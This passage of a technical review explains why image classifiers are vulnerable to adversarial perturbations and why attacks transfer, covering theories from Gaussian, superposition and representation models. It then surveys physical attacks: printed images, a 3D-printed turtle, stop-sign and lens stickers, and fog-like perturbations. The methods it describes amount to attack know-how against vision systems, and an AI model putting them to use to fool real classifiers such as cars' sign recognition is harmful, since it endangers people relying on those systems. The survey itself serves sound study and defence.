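$$x \sim \mathcal{N}(y\,\mu,\ \Sigma).$$

The two classes form clouds of points centred at μ and −μ, and the covariance matrix Σ describes how widely the points spread in each direction. The most accurate classifier is $\mathrm{sign}(x^\top \Sigma^{-1}\mu)$. If the measurements are independent, this rule weights each measurement by its class average divided by its variance. A measurement that hardly varies within a class therefore gets a large weight, even if its average differs only slightly between the classes.

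Suppose cats are class +1 and dogs class −1, and we take two independent measurements. Ear shape, $x_1$, averages +2 for cats and −2 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 1. A faint texture, $x_2$, averages +0.3 for cats and −0.3 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The classifier weights each measurement by its average for cats divided by its variance. The weights are 2/1² = 2 and 0.3/0.1² = 30, so the score is $2x_1 + 30x_2$. For cats, the score averages 13 with a standard deviation of 3.6, and the classifier is right 99.98% of the time.

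An attacker now moves each point by an L2 distance of 0.5. The most effective direction is parallel to the weight vector, so nearly all of the change goes into the texture. This lowers a cat's score by 0.5 × √(2² + 30²), or about 15. The average cat then scores −2, and accuracy falls to 29%.

The L2 norm treats a change of 0.5 in ear shape and a change of 0.5 in texture as equal. Measured in standard deviations, which is what matters for telling the classes apart, the change is half a unit for ear shape and five units for texture. Ilyas and colleagues attribute vulnerability in this model to the mismatch between the two distances. If the attacker pays a penalty for large perturbations, and *C* sets how heavy the penalty is, the attack raises the loss by

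$$\mathrm{tr}\Big[\big(I + (C\,\Sigma - I)^{-1}\big)^2\Big] - d,$$

where *d* is the number of measurements. With *C* = 200 and our variances of 1 and 0.01, the increase is 3.01. With the same total variance divided equally between the two measurements, it is only 0.04. Ilyas and colleagues prove that an equal division always gives the smallest increase for a given total.

In this model, adversarial training leaves μ unchanged and replaces Σ with

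$$\Sigma_r = \tfrac12\Sigma + \tfrac1\lambda I + \sqrt{\tfrac1\lambda\Sigma + \tfrac14\Sigma^2}.$$

The theorem gives only a range for λ, which shrinks as the budget grows. For example, if 1/λ = 0.25, the variances become 1.46 and 0.31.

| Classifier | Weight on ear shape | Weight on texture | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate on clean points | 2 | 30 | 99.98% | 28.6% |
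| Adversarially trained | 1.37 | 0.98 | 98.6% | 94.5% |
| Ear shape only | 1 | 0 | 97.7% | 93.3% |

The adversarially trained classifier does better than one that ignores the texture, even under attack, so giving a non-robust feature a small weight can still help. Adversarial training also turns the classifier's gradient towards the line between the two class centres, reducing the angle between the gradient and that line from 78 degrees to 27. Ilyas and colleagues suggest that this is why the gradients of adversarially trained networks look more like the objects in the pictures.

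The example also reproduces the permuted-label result. If we move every dog by 0.5 towards "cat" and label it "cat", and do the reverse for every cat, the points labelled "cat" have an average ear shape of −1.97, typical of dogs, and an average texture of +0.20, closer to cats. The best classifier for these points has weights of −1.97 on ear shape and 19.9 on texture. It gets 77% of clean points right, although its weight on ear shape has the wrong sign. With a budget below about 0.3, the average texture would not change sign, so both weights would have the wrong sign and the classifier would mislabel most clean points.

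Two classifiers trained on separate samples of these clouds would estimate nearly the same μ and Σ, so a perturbation computed on one would work on the other. However, the model assumes that a useful measurement with very little variance exists. It also has only two classes, so it can't explain why two networks would agree on one wrong label out of many.

### Vulnerability in networks that have learned nothing

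Some explanations of adversarial examples don't involve useful features. For certain data distributions in many dimensions, every decision boundary must pass close to a large share of the points, so no classifier can be robust. Ilyas and colleagues reply that adversarial training does produce fairly robust classifiers on standard image datasets, so this cannot be the whole explanation. Another proposal is that overfitting tilts the boundary until it lies close to the data. That would explain why small changes can fool a classifier, but not why a new network can learn real classes from them. Some researchers also connect adversarial errors with errors in random noise, but this connection doesn't explain what causes either.

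*A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (2021) proves that one step along the gradient is enough to fool most two-layer networks with random weights. The step works because these networks behave almost linearly over large regions of input space, as Goodfellow and colleagues had suggested trained networks do. Since the networks are untrained, the perturbations contain no information about classes such as cats or dogs. *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training* (2022) extends the result to trained two-layer networks whose weights have stayed close to their random starting values. The perturbation needed is of the order of the picture's length divided by √*d*, where *d* is the number of input values. For a CIFAR-10 picture, *d* is 3,072, so the perturbation is about 1.8% of the picture's length, ignoring constants.

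A model's vulnerability to adversarial perturbations is not by itself evidence that the perturbations contain class information. Crawford and colleagues similarly describe their adversarial bugs as blind spots of one set of weights. A theory of transfer has to explain how information from the training data gets into the perturbation.

### Perturbations as sums of training pictures

A very simple classifier shows one way this can happen. Let its weights be the average of the training pictures, each multiplied by its label of +1 or −1:

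$$w = \frac1N\sum_{n=1}^N y_n x_n .$$

The best perturbation towards label *t* is $t\,\varepsilon\,w/\lVert w\rVert$, which is itself a sum of training pictures. Now give every picture a random label $t_n$, add the perturbation towards that label, and compute a new classifier from the results in the same way. Its weights are

$$w' = \frac1N\sum_{n=1}^N t_n x_n + \varepsilon\,\frac{w}{\lVert w\rVert}.$$

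Because the labels are random, the first term mostly cancels, while every perturbation contributes the same multiple of *w*. Suppose each picture changes the new classifier's total score on some test picture by about 1, up or down, and each perturbation changes it by 0.05 toward the old classifier's answer. With 10,000 pictures, the pictures' contributions add up to about √10,000 = 100, up or down, and the perturbations' contributions add up to 500. The new classifier then mostly agrees with the old one, although each perturbation has only a twentieth of the effect of the picture it was added to.

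*Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations* (Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki, 2024) proves a version of this for neural networks with one hidden layer and two classes. The proof assumes that training continues indefinitely and that the training pictures, as vectors, are nearly perpendicular to one another. Spencer Frei and colleagues had shown that such a network classifies a test picture *z* by the sign of $\sum_n \lambda_n y_n \langle x_n, z\rangle$, where every $\lambda_n$ is positive. An attack on this boundary again adds a weighted sum of the training pictures. With enough pictures and dimensions, a network trained on the randomly relabelled pictures gives the same answers as the original network for most test inputs. The exceptions are inputs that strongly resemble a few training pictures and have little in common with the rest, because the wrong stored labels can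 then outweigh the perturbations.

These assumptions are far from practice. At most 3,072 vectors can be mutually perpendicular in the space of CIFAR-10 pictures, but the training set has 50,000 pictures. The theorem also limits the perturbation budget to the order of √(*d*/*N*), whereas practical budgets grow as √*d*. For 50,000 pictures, the two differ by a factor of about 224.

Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024), in *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations*, removed both restrictions. Their later theorem holds for any data distribution, any budget and an ordinary one-step gradient attack, though still for two classes. It requires a hidden layer so wide that training hardly moves the weights of any one unit, which researchers call lazy training. For the simplest loss, the perturbation of picture $x_n$ is parallel to

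$$\frac{T}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} y_k\,\Phi(x_n,x_k)\,x_k + \xi_n ,$$

where *T* is the training time. The factor Φ is always positive and is larger for training pictures that resemble $x_n$. The remainder $\xi_n$ comes mainly from the random starting weights. At *T* = 0 only this remainder is left, as in an untrained network, but the sum outgrows it as training continues, and also as the number of pixels rises.

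This formula may explain why perturbations transfer between networks that differ only in their starting weights, since such networks share the sum but not the remainder. Consistent with this, *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?* (2022) found that three wide two-layer networks trained on MNIST from different random starts had almost the same loss gradients. All three gradients were close to that of the neural tangent kernel, a fixed measure of similarity between inputs that describes how very wide networks learn.

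Kumano and colleagues prove that the new network agrees with the original on a test picture if simplified formulas for the two networks' scores give values that have the same sign and are both far enough from zero. More pixels always make that distance easier to reach, while more pictures, longer training and a larger budget help only up to a point.

The theorem is about whether the networks agree, not whether either is correct, so it is compatible with Wallace's view that perturbation learning is a form of distillation. It also has limited relevance to deep networks, because it treats a perturbation as a mixture of raw pictures, whereas Kumano and colleagues acknowledge that deep networks use higher-level features. The required width grows with *d*², which for CIFAR-10 is over nine million before accounting for constants and training time, although 100 hidden units were enough in their tests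 on artificial data.

Deliberately shifted labels are harder to explain than random ones. In the averaging classifier with two classes, giving every picture the opposite label turns the first term of *w*′ into −*w*. The perturbations then outweigh the visible difference between the classes only if ε is larger than the length of *w*. The Gaussian example avoids this problem because its classifier takes variance into account, so a small change in texture can matter more than a large change in ear shape. In their earlier paper, Kumano and colleagues treat opposite labels only under the added assumption that standard networks rely mainly on non-robust features.

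In the earlier paper, Kumano and colleagues also added perturbations to random noise instead of pictures, so no visible object could help the new network. The table gives the network's accuracy on clean test pictures for L2 perturbations, where guessing gives 10%.

| Dataset | On pictures, random wrong label | On pictures, next label in order | On noise, random label |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 92.9% | 38.4% | 27.9% |
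| Fashion-MNIST | 54.8% | 25.1% | 30.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 77.1% | 42.8% | 10.2% |

The network learned something about the digit and clothing classes, though it had never been shown a picture of them, but it learned nothing about the CIFAR-10 classes, perhaps because features learned on noise are of little use on photographs. On artificial data that better met the theorem's assumptions, accuracy rose from 63% with 100 dimensions to 99% with 10,000. Perturbations that changed only a few pixels also worked on CIFAR-10 pictures, with 54.9% accuracy when the wrong labels were chosen at random and 16.8% when each was the next label in order.

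### Features that share dimensions

According to the superposition account, the cause lies in the network's internal representation, the list of numbers *h* that a layer computes from the picture. Researchers often describe *h* as a sum of features, $h = \sum_i a_i v_i$, where $v_i$ is the direction for feature *i* and $a_i$ is the feature's strength. If *h* contains *m* numbers, at most *m* directions can be perpendicular to one another. A network in superposition represents more than *m* features, so some of their directions overlap. ResNet-18, for example, computes scores for 1,000 ImageNet classes from 512 numbers, so its class directions cannot all be perpendicular.

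To find out how strongly feature *j* is present, the next layer projects *h* onto $v_j$. If all directions have length 1, Stevinson and colleagues write the result as

$$v_j^\top h = a_j + \sum_{i\neq j} a_i\,(v_j^\top v_i).$$

The term $a_j$ is the feature's true strength, and the sum is interference from features with overlapping directions. Ordinary pictures contain only a few features at a time, which keeps the interference small. An attacker can make the interference build up by adding small amounts of many features in a combination that ordinary pictures never contain.

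For a linear network with encoder $W_e$ and class directions $w_c$, Stevinson and colleagues prove that the most effective L2 perturbation for raising class *k* relative to class *j* is

$$\delta \propto W_e^\top (w_k - w_j).$$

Each input changes in proportion to how closely its direction aligns with $w_k - w_j$, even if it is unrelated to both classes.

In a toy example, a network receives three inputs that measure the evidence for "cat", "dog" and "frog". The true class is the one with the most evidence. The network has to compress the three inputs into two numbers. It uses the directions (1, 0) for cat, (0, 1) for dog and (0.71, 0.71) for frog, both to store the evidence and to read it out. An input of (1, 0, 0) gives logits of 1, 0 and 0.71, so the network correctly returns "cat".

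The formula gives a perturbation towards "frog" proportional to (−0.29, 0.71, 0.29), which changes the dog evidence most. At an L2 length of 0.4, the input becomes (0.86, 0.35, 0.14), which still has the most evidence for cat and the least for frog. But the logits for cat, dog and frog are now 0.96, 0.45 and 0.99, so the network returns "frog". This happens because the dog and frog directions overlap, so dog evidence also counts towards "frog".

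A second network stores frog along (0.71, −0.71) instead. Here dog evidence counts against "frog", so the same altered input gives logits of 0.96, 0.24 and 0.51, and the network still returns "cat". Stevinson and colleagues use these two arrangements to show that the number of dimensions alone does not determine which attacks work. If the second network's directions had been a rotated copy of the first's, every overlap would have been the same and the attack would have worked just as well. With three dimensions and perpendicular directions, the best attack would lower the cat evidence and raise the frog evidence by equal amounts. The network's answer would then change only when frog really had the most evidence.

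### Controlling the overlap

Stevinson and colleagues trained larger versions of this network, in which several inputs supply the evidence for each class. Projected gradient descent found perturbations that closely matched the predicted ones (cosine similarity 0.92 to 0.97). This is expected in a linear network, since the formula follows directly from the gradient. The transfer experiments are more informative because the geometry was free to vary in them.

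In one experiment, networks were trained from different random starts on data with three kinds of correlation. When the evidence for each class appeared independently, the networks arranged their class directions differently, and 5% of attacks transferred. When classes came in pairs that tended to appear together, 33% transferred. In the most constrained data, the classes formed a circle in which neighbours often appeared together. The networks arranged their class directions in nearly the same way, and 98% of attacks transferred.

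For six classes in two dimensions, the similarity between the networks' geometries rose in the same order, from 0.18 to 0.47 to 0.92. With 90 classes in 30 dimensions, pairing raised it only from 0.17 to 0.25, so weak correlations may do little to align larger networks.

When the representation had as many dimensions as there were classes, none of the 1,000 attacks tried at each tested budget succeeded. An attack succeeded if it changed the network's answer without changing the true class, which the experimenters could recompute from the inputs. With two dimensions, accuracy under attack fell from 98.7% for two classes to 11.1% for eight. Part of this drop may be unrelated to overlap, because more classes also mean more possible wrong answers.

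Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested whether superposition and adversarial vulnerability affect each other, using a network that compresses 100 features into 20 numbers and then reconstructs them. When they increased superposition by making each feature rarer in the data, vulnerability also increased, except for a dip where the network placed features in opposite pairs. Adversarial training reduced the number of features per dimension. In the pair of networks they compared in detail, the one without adversarial training had twice as much interference between features on average.

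Gorton and Lewis also suggest that superposition explains perturbation learning, because perturbations contain combinations of features that are useful on clean pictures. In the toy model, a new network could learn that frog evidence counts most for "frog", even though the perturbation from cat to "frog" contains more dog than frog evidence. The perturbation from dog to "frog" is proportional to (0.71, −0.29, 0.29), and the average of the two is (0.21, 0.21, 0.29), so frog evidence is the largest component when the network trains on both. Superposition is therefore at least compatible with perturbation learning in this model.

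### Superposition in image classifiers

Stevinson and colleagues then trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10, with a bottleneck of 2 to 10 dimensions just before the ten class scores. For each successful attack, they used the overlaps between class directions to predict how it would affect the eight classes other than the original and new answers. They compared these predictions with how strongly the pixel changes pushed towards each of those classes. In one attack that changed the answer from "truck" to "car", the perturbation also pushed away from "horse" and towards "ship". The average correlation was 0.89 with two dimensions and fell to 0.81, 0.59 and 0.16 with three, five and ten.

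The account predicts this fall, but the correlation measures an attack's side effects rather than the reason it succeeds. If two class directions overlap, raising one score tends to raise the other, whatever made the attack possible. Accuracy under attack tests the cause more directly, and it hardly changed: at a budget of 2/255, it was 11.5% with the narrowest bottleneck and 13.8% with the widest. Stevinson and colleagues cite these figures as evidence that the vulnerability does not come from reduced capacity, since clean accuracy rose from 57.6% to 89.1% over the same range. The figures also show that removing most of the overlap in the last layer does not make a classifier robust. The cause may be overlap in earlier layers or something else.

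The pattern also appears without an explicit bottleneck. When Stevinson and colleagues increased weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, the representation's effective dimension fell from 29 to 6 and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 from different random starts also had similar overlaps, with cat closer to dog, for instance. But this shared geometry disappeared in a transformer pretrained on ImageNet and then adapted to CIFAR-10. Its accuracy was near 100%, and each run spaced the classes about equally but in a random order. If attacks transfer because of shared class geometry, they should transfer poorly between such networks, which would be a good test of the account.

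Gorton and Lewis could measure superposition in real networks only indirectly, by training sparse autoencoders on ResNet-18 models. A sparse autoencoder reconstructs a layer's output from a small number of active features. The reconstructions were better for adversarially trained models, which Gorton and Lewis interpret as less superposition. They know of no other explanation, but adversarially trained models may simply ignore fine detail, which would leave less to reconstruct. They also found that projected gradient descent raised the number of active features in the last stage from 126 to 351, which is consistent with interference, while a one-step attack raised it only to 128.

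Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but have not shown that it is necessary. Gorton and Lewis point out that nobody can yet change superposition directly in a real network, so how much of the vulnerability it causes is still unknown.

### Perturbing the input or the representation

Two networks can give identical answers while storing their features along quite different directions. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, used this fact to compare attacks on the input with attacks on the representation. Let one network compute $f(x) = w\cdot\phi(x)$, where φ(*x*) is its representation. Let another use the representation $Q^{-1}\phi(x)$ and the readout weights $Q^\top w$, where *Q* is any invertible matrix. The two changes cancel, so the networks give the same output for every input. Any change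 to the input therefore affects both equally:

$$(Q^\top w)\cdot Q^{-1}\phi(x+\delta) = w\cdot\phi(x+\delta).$$

If an attacker instead adds δ directly to the representation, the original network's output changes by *w* · δ and the other's by *w* · (*Q*δ). These changes usually differ. For example, suppose the original network has the representation (2, 1) and the weights (3, 1), so it outputs 7. A second network that stores the two numbers in the opposite order has the representation (1, 2) and the weights (1, 3), and also outputs 7. Adding (−1.5, −0.5) to the representation lowers the output by 5 in the original network but by only 3 in the other.

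In high dimensions, much less of the effect carries over. Suppose *Q* is a random rotation or reflection in *H* dimensions. The transfer ratio *R* is the effect on the other network divided by the effect on the original. It is equally likely to be positive or negative, and its average size is

$$\mathbb{E}|R| \approx \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi H}} .$$

For *H* = 512, this gives √(2/1608.5), or about 0.035. The perturbation's effect on the other network is on average 3.5% as large, and half the time it is in the opposite direction. Quadrupling the number of dimensions only halves this average size, but large ratios become extremely unlikely. By Gupta and colleagues' bound, the chance of a ratio of at least 0.2 in either direction is below 1 in 13,000 for 512 dimensions.

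To test this, they trained ten ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 that differed only in their random seeds. They then attacked some of the networks by computing a single perturbation to make them give 20 images of one class a chosen wrong label. Perturbations of the input produced that label about as often, or slightly less often, on the other networks. Perturbations of internal layers worked on the attacked networks but transferred much worse. Of these, perturbations of the earliest layer transferred best, perhaps because the networks' representations had not yet diverged much there. Attacking more networks at once did not seem to help.

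Gupta and colleagues also found the expected exception in language models. Perturbations of internal representations mostly failed to transfer between independently developed models, but they did transfer between versions of one model given different further training. The representations of those versions were still closely aligned.

The CIFAR-10 test is small, and all ten networks had the same design. The proof also assumes that the two networks give the same output for every possible input, including perturbed ones. Real networks that agree on ordinary pictures may disagree on altered ones, as Nakkiran's perturbations show, so the proof does not explain why separately trained networks respond alike to an attack. One reason, according to the superposition account, is that similar data lead to similar overlaps. The two results are closely related in the linear toy model, because networks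 whose directions are rotated copies of each other have the same overlaps and compute the same function.

### Predictions for the three kinds of transfer

None of these theories covers all three kinds of transfer across labels. Most of the proofs concern only two classes. Dominant labels are the least well explained, since none of these theories predicts which label will dominate under a universal perturbation.

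| Theory | A new network learns the true classes from perturbed pictures | One perturbation sends many classes to the same wrong label | A second model gives the same wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian model (Ilyas and colleagues) | Yes, if the budget can reverse a useful feature | One pattern works on every member of a class, but there are only two classes | Both models err together, but there is only one wrong label |
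| Sums of training pictures (Kumano and colleagues) | Yes, under the stated conditions | Perturbations of different pictures share the same ingredients, but there are only two classes | Likely for wide networks trained on the same data, but there is only one wrong label |
| Superposition (Stevinson and colleagues; Gorton and Lewis) | Suggested, without a proof | Possible, because one direction can raise the same score for many inputs | Yes, if the class directions overlap in the same way |
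| Same function, different representation (Gupta and colleagues) | No prediction | No prediction | Yes for changes to the input; generally no for changes to the representation |

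## Adversarial patterns printed, photographed and built into objects

In nearly all the experiments so far, the attacker set the exact numbers that the network received. Someone who alters a real object controls only its surface, which a camera then captures in changing light. These physical patterns lie between computed pixel changes and natural changes, because the attacker computes the pattern but can't choose the view.

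### Printed and photographed pictures

In *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) tested whether ordinary adversarial perturbations still fool a classifier after the pictures are printed and photographed. They attacked Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier. They printed the clean and altered pictures on an office printer, then photographed the sheets indoors with a handheld phone, roughly straight on. Codes in the corners of each sheet let a program straighten the photographs and crop each picture to its original size.

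The experiment used the one-step fast gradient sign method, an iterative version of it, and an iterative attack that targets the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability. Each row of the table gives error rates for about 100 randomly chosen pictures. The last column gives the destruction rate, which is the share of pictures that the network classified correctly again once the altered version was photographed, out of those it classified correctly when clean and wrongly when altered.

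| Attack and budget | Errors on altered files | Errors on photos of altered prints | Errors on photos of clean prints | Destruction rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step, 16/255 | 63.7% | 63.6% | 20.2% | 12.5% |
| Iterative, 16/255 | 71.6% | 51.0% | 27.1% | 40.4% |
| Least likely class, 16/255 | 99.0% | 40.0% | 28.9% | 72.2% |
| One step, 4/255 | 66.7% | 47.1% | 27.5% | 46.7% |
| Iterative, 4/255 | 87.3% | 52.0% | 36.3% | 52.4% |
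| Least likely class, 4/255 | 90.2% | 24.2% | 23.2% | 90.3% |

At 16/255, the one-step attack caused as many errors after photographing as before. The iterative least-likely-class attack fooled the network on 99% of the digital files, but its photographed prints caused only 11 percentage points more errors than clean ones. At 4/255, the difference was one point. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that iterative attacks rely on subtler patterns, which printing and photographing destroy more easily. One-step attacks have also transferred better than iterative ones between some networks, perhaps for a similar reason.

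Another test used only pictures for which the attack had produced a wrong label with at least 80% confidence. With the one-step attack at 16/255, these survived better than the unfiltered pictures, with a destruction rate of 5.1%. With the iterative attack, they survived less well, and the rate rose from 40.4% to 60.0%. High confidence on the digital file may depend on a precise combination of pixel values that a camera can't reproduce.

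To find out which effects of printing and photographing stop altered pictures from fooling the network, Kurakin and colleagues applied simple digital changes to 1,000 of them. They counted an example as destroyed if the network recovered the correct label. Changes in brightness and contrast destroyed fewer than 5% of the one-step and ordinary iterative examples, and fewer than 20% of those aimed at the least likely class. Blur, noise and JPEG compression destroyed up to 80% or 90% of the iterative ones. Because the researchers counted only recoveries of the correct label, their results don't show how often a photograph still received the target label.

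### Why a change of view removes most perturbations

Luo, Boix and colleagues (2015), in *Foveation-based Mechanisms Alleviate Adversarial Examples*, had already proposed an explanation. They found that ImageNet networks respond almost linearly to small changes on an object they recognise. If *T* crops or shifts the picture, the score for the altered picture is then roughly

$$f(T(x+\delta)) \approx f(T(x)) + w^\top T(\delta).$$

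Training teaches the network to recognise the object at different sizes and positions, so the first term hardly changes. It doesn't teach the network to respond the same way to a shifted perturbation, so the second term shrinks. In their experiments, cropping the picture around the object restored almost all the accuracy that the attack had removed. This worked even when the attack had allowed for one particular crop, because a different crop could be used.

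In the earlier weighted sum, a perturbation of 8/255 lowered the frog's score by 9.6, from 5 to −4.6. If the perturbation shifts by one pixel, each change is multiplied by a neighbouring pixel's weight. If the signs of neighbouring weights are unrelated, about half the changes then raise the score instead of lowering it, and the total effect falls to about zero. Under the same assumption, a blur that averages each pixel with its eight neighbours reduces the effect to about 1.1. Moving the camera back does something similar, because several printed dots then fall on one camera pixel. Shifting and blurring change the frog's image much less, because neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar values. A change in contrast scales the frog and the perturbation together, which may be why it weakens the attack so little.

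*NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (Lu, Sibai and colleagues, 2017) measured how distance affects attacks on YOLO, a detector that finds and labels objects in a scene. The team altered pictures of stop signs by up to 51/255 and printed them on ordinary paper. With the iterative attack, YOLO detected the altered signs 45% as often as clean prints from 0.5 metres away, and 96% as often from 1.5 metres. However, it detected only 28% of the clean prints at 1.5 metres, so the attack had fewer detections to prevent.

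Distance does not always weaken a perturbation. When Lu and colleagues used a one-step attack on a sign classifier, in a comparison of only 30 signs, the relative detection rate fell from 70% at 0.5 metres to 23% at 1.5 metres. They attribute this to coarser patterns that are easier to make out from further away. They left open whether anyone could make a pattern that works from most distances and angles.

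### Optimising over many views

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, showed that this is possible. Their method, expectation over transformation, includes the changes of view in the search. Let *T* now be a distribution of transformations *t*, such as rotations, changes of distance and changes of lighting. The attacker looks for an altered input *x*′ that solves

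$$\max_{x'}\ \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[\log P(y_t \mid t(x'))\big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[d(t(x'),t(x))\big]<\varepsilon .$$

Here $y_t$ is the target label and *d* measures the visible difference between two pictures. The first expression is the average log-probability of the target label over all views. The constraint limits the average difference between the two pictures after the transformation, as the camera would record them. In practice, they replaced the constraint with a penalty on colour differences, measured on a scale designed to match human perception.

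For a solid object, *x* is the colour pattern on its surface, and the search runs as follows.

1. Choose a three-dimensional model, such as a turtle, and a random target label.
2. Draw 40 random views of it, with different rotations, distances, lighting and plain backgrounds.
3. Render each view. For a fixed view, every pixel of the rendering is a weighted sum of surface colours plus a constant, so the program can pass the classifier's gradient back to the surface.
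4. Change the surface colours to raise the average log-probability of the target label, minus the penalty.
5. Repeat, replacing at least eight of the 40 views each time.

In the weighted sum, this means choosing each pixel's change according to the average of the weights applied to it across positions. For nine positions (the original and the eight one-pixel shifts around it), a perturbation of 8/255 lowers the score by about 2.6 at every position, instead of by 9.6 at one position and almost nothing at the others. Changing the frog's label at all nine positions takes about 15/255 per pixel, compared with about 4/255 for a single position. Athalye and colleagues also report that a wider range of transformations generally requires a larger perturbation.

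They tested the method in simulation and then 3D-printed two objects in colour, a turtle and a baseball. For these, the search also allowed for camera noise and errors in the printed colours. The target labels, again chosen at random, were "rifle" for the turtle and "espresso" for the baseball.

| Test on Inception v3 | Correct without the pattern | Correct with the pattern | Target label with the pattern |
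|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 flat pictures, simulated views | 70.0% | 0.9% | 96.4% |
| 200 object and target pairs, simulated views | 68.8% | 1.1% | 83.4% |
| Printed turtle, 100 photographs | 100% | 2% | 82% |
| Printed baseball, 100 photographs | 100% | 10% | 59% |

The remaining 16 photographs of the turtle and 31 of the baseball received other wrong labels. These results show that an optimised pattern can still produce a label chosen in advance when the view changes greatly. However, the attackers printed only two objects, had full access to the classifier, and had no guarantee that the method would work for views outside the chosen distribution.

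The table also doesn't show how often ordinary changes of view cause errors. The classifier labelled the unaltered turtle and baseball correctly in every photograph, but labelled unaltered objects in simulation correctly only 68.8% of the time. The simulated views included arbitrary rotations against plain backgrounds, so they don't represent what a camera would normally record. The search optimised the colours for randomly drawn poses and did not look for the pose that would cause the most errors.

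The wrong labels suggest that even when a new view misses the exact target, the perturbation still pushes it towards related labels. When the turtle was not labelled "rifle", the most common label was "revolver", followed by "holster" and "assault rifle". The baseball was often labelled "coffee" or "bakery". Athalye and colleagues also report from preliminary experiments that universal perturbations do not necessarily withstand transformations. Park and colleagues found that universal perturbations keep some effect after a shift of several pixels. The two findings are compatible because rotation and rescaling are harsher changes than a small shift.

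### Stickers on road signs and camera lenses

An attacker may be able to cover only part of an existing object. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) optimised black and white stickers for a real stop sign, using photographs from various distances and angles as well as simulated changes. The stickers looked like graffiti or abstract art. One classifier labelled the sign "Speed Limit 45" in all 15 test positions and in 84.8% of the video frames taken from a moving car. Another classifier, tested with stickers made for it, gave the target label in 80% of positions and 87.5% of frames. In the baseline video for the 45 mph test, the classifier labelled every frame of the clean sign correctly, so the stickers rather than the changing view caused the errors.

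These were small classifiers that Eykholt and colleagues had built themselves, and they cropped the sign out of each picture by hand. With partly random crops, the average targeted success rates fell to 70% and 60%. They also put a sticker on a coffee mug, which made Inception v3 label it "cash machine" in ten of 14 views. In the other four, the model labeled it "pitcher", which is much closer to a mug. So when a physical attack misses its target, the wrong label can resemble either the target or the true class.

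Products on the market are harder to fool. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tried published sign-hiding attacks on four commercial car models. These were transfer attacks, since the attackers had no access to the cars' networks. Of 30 combinations of sign, attack, source model and car, two worked reliably and 28 had no effect. The overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers.

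Wang, Xie and colleagues found another likely reason, which has little to do with the networks. Once such a car recognises a sign, its software often keeps the sign in memory until the car has passed it. An attack therefore hides the sign only if it succeeds every time the system could recognise it. If an attack succeeded 90% of the time on each of ten independent occasions, it would hide the sign on only 35% of drives. Video frames are not independent, but the calculation shows how a success rate per frame can overstate how often an attack hides a sign.

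Li, Schmidt and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial camera stickers*, put the pattern on the camera lens rather than on an object. Small dots on a transparent sticker appear in the picture as blurry, translucent spots, and printing a smaller dot makes the spot fainter rather than smaller. The attacker therefore can't use fine pixel patterns, and the same spots must work on every view. With one sticker, a ResNet-50 labelled a keyboard "mouse" in 548 of 1,000 video frames and correctly in 271. Another sticker made it label a street sign "guitar pick" in 605 frames. Random spots could also cause errors, so how often the model gives the attacker's target label is more informative than how often it is wrong. In a digital test with 50 pairs of randomly chosen classes, simulated spots raised the rate of target labels from 0% to 31%.

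### Larger, visible and local patterns

To survive printing and changes of view, a pattern usually has to be larger or coarser than an ordinary pixel perturbation. According to *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026), physical patches are typically posters or stickers that keep working when they or the object move or rotate. The usual norms describe these patches poorly. Suppose a sticker on a sign covers 5% of a picture and changes the values there by 128/255. Compared with a perturbation that changes every value by the usual 8/255, its L-infinity norm is 16 times as large and its L2 norm is 3.6 times as large. Yet the sticker leaves 95% of the picture unchanged, and a person can still read the sign.

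Attackers therefore replace the small-norm limit with other constraints, such as a fixed area, printable colours and smooth transitions. These constraints depend on the object and the camera, so success rates are difficult to compare across studies. Some of Athalye and colleagues' simulated patterns are hard to see, so a pattern does not always need to be obvious to survive.

The pattern that works best in simulated tests may also not be the one that works best outdoors. In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) compared patches on a car's roof with strips on the ground around it. The strips were most effective in digital tests, but the roof patch, about 1.2 by 0.8 metres, worked better outdoors because it stayed visible. Adding simulated weather to the optimisation did not necessarily improve the patches.

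### A perturbation that looks like haze

An attacker can also disguise a perturbation as a natural change. Zhuang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Physically-Induced Atmospheric Adversarial Perturbations*, did this with FogFool, an attack on classifiers of aerial and satellite pictures. It starts with a random cloudy pattern *C*, of the kind that graphics programs use for smoke and fog, and blends it into the picture *x*. At the usual settings, the result is

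$$x' = 0.4\,x + 0.48\,C + 0.12 .$$

The attack then changes *C* in 20 gradient steps and smooths it slightly after each. Before these steps, most of the eight networks kept more than 90% of their clean accuracy in fog of this density. Afterward, the fog fooled the networks on an average of 96.8% of pictures in one collection and 99.96% in another.

Most of these errors are therefore due to the search rather than the haze. Each gradient step changes *C* by 1/255, so 20 steps can change a pixel of the final picture by at most 20 × 0.48 = 9.6 of its 255 levels. This is close to the usual limit of 8/255 per pixel. The fog also reduces the picture's own contrast to 40%, so a change of 9.6 levels is equivalent to 24 levels on a clear picture. FogFool has no explicit norm limit, but its harmful fog differs from its harmless fog mainly by a small computed perturbation.

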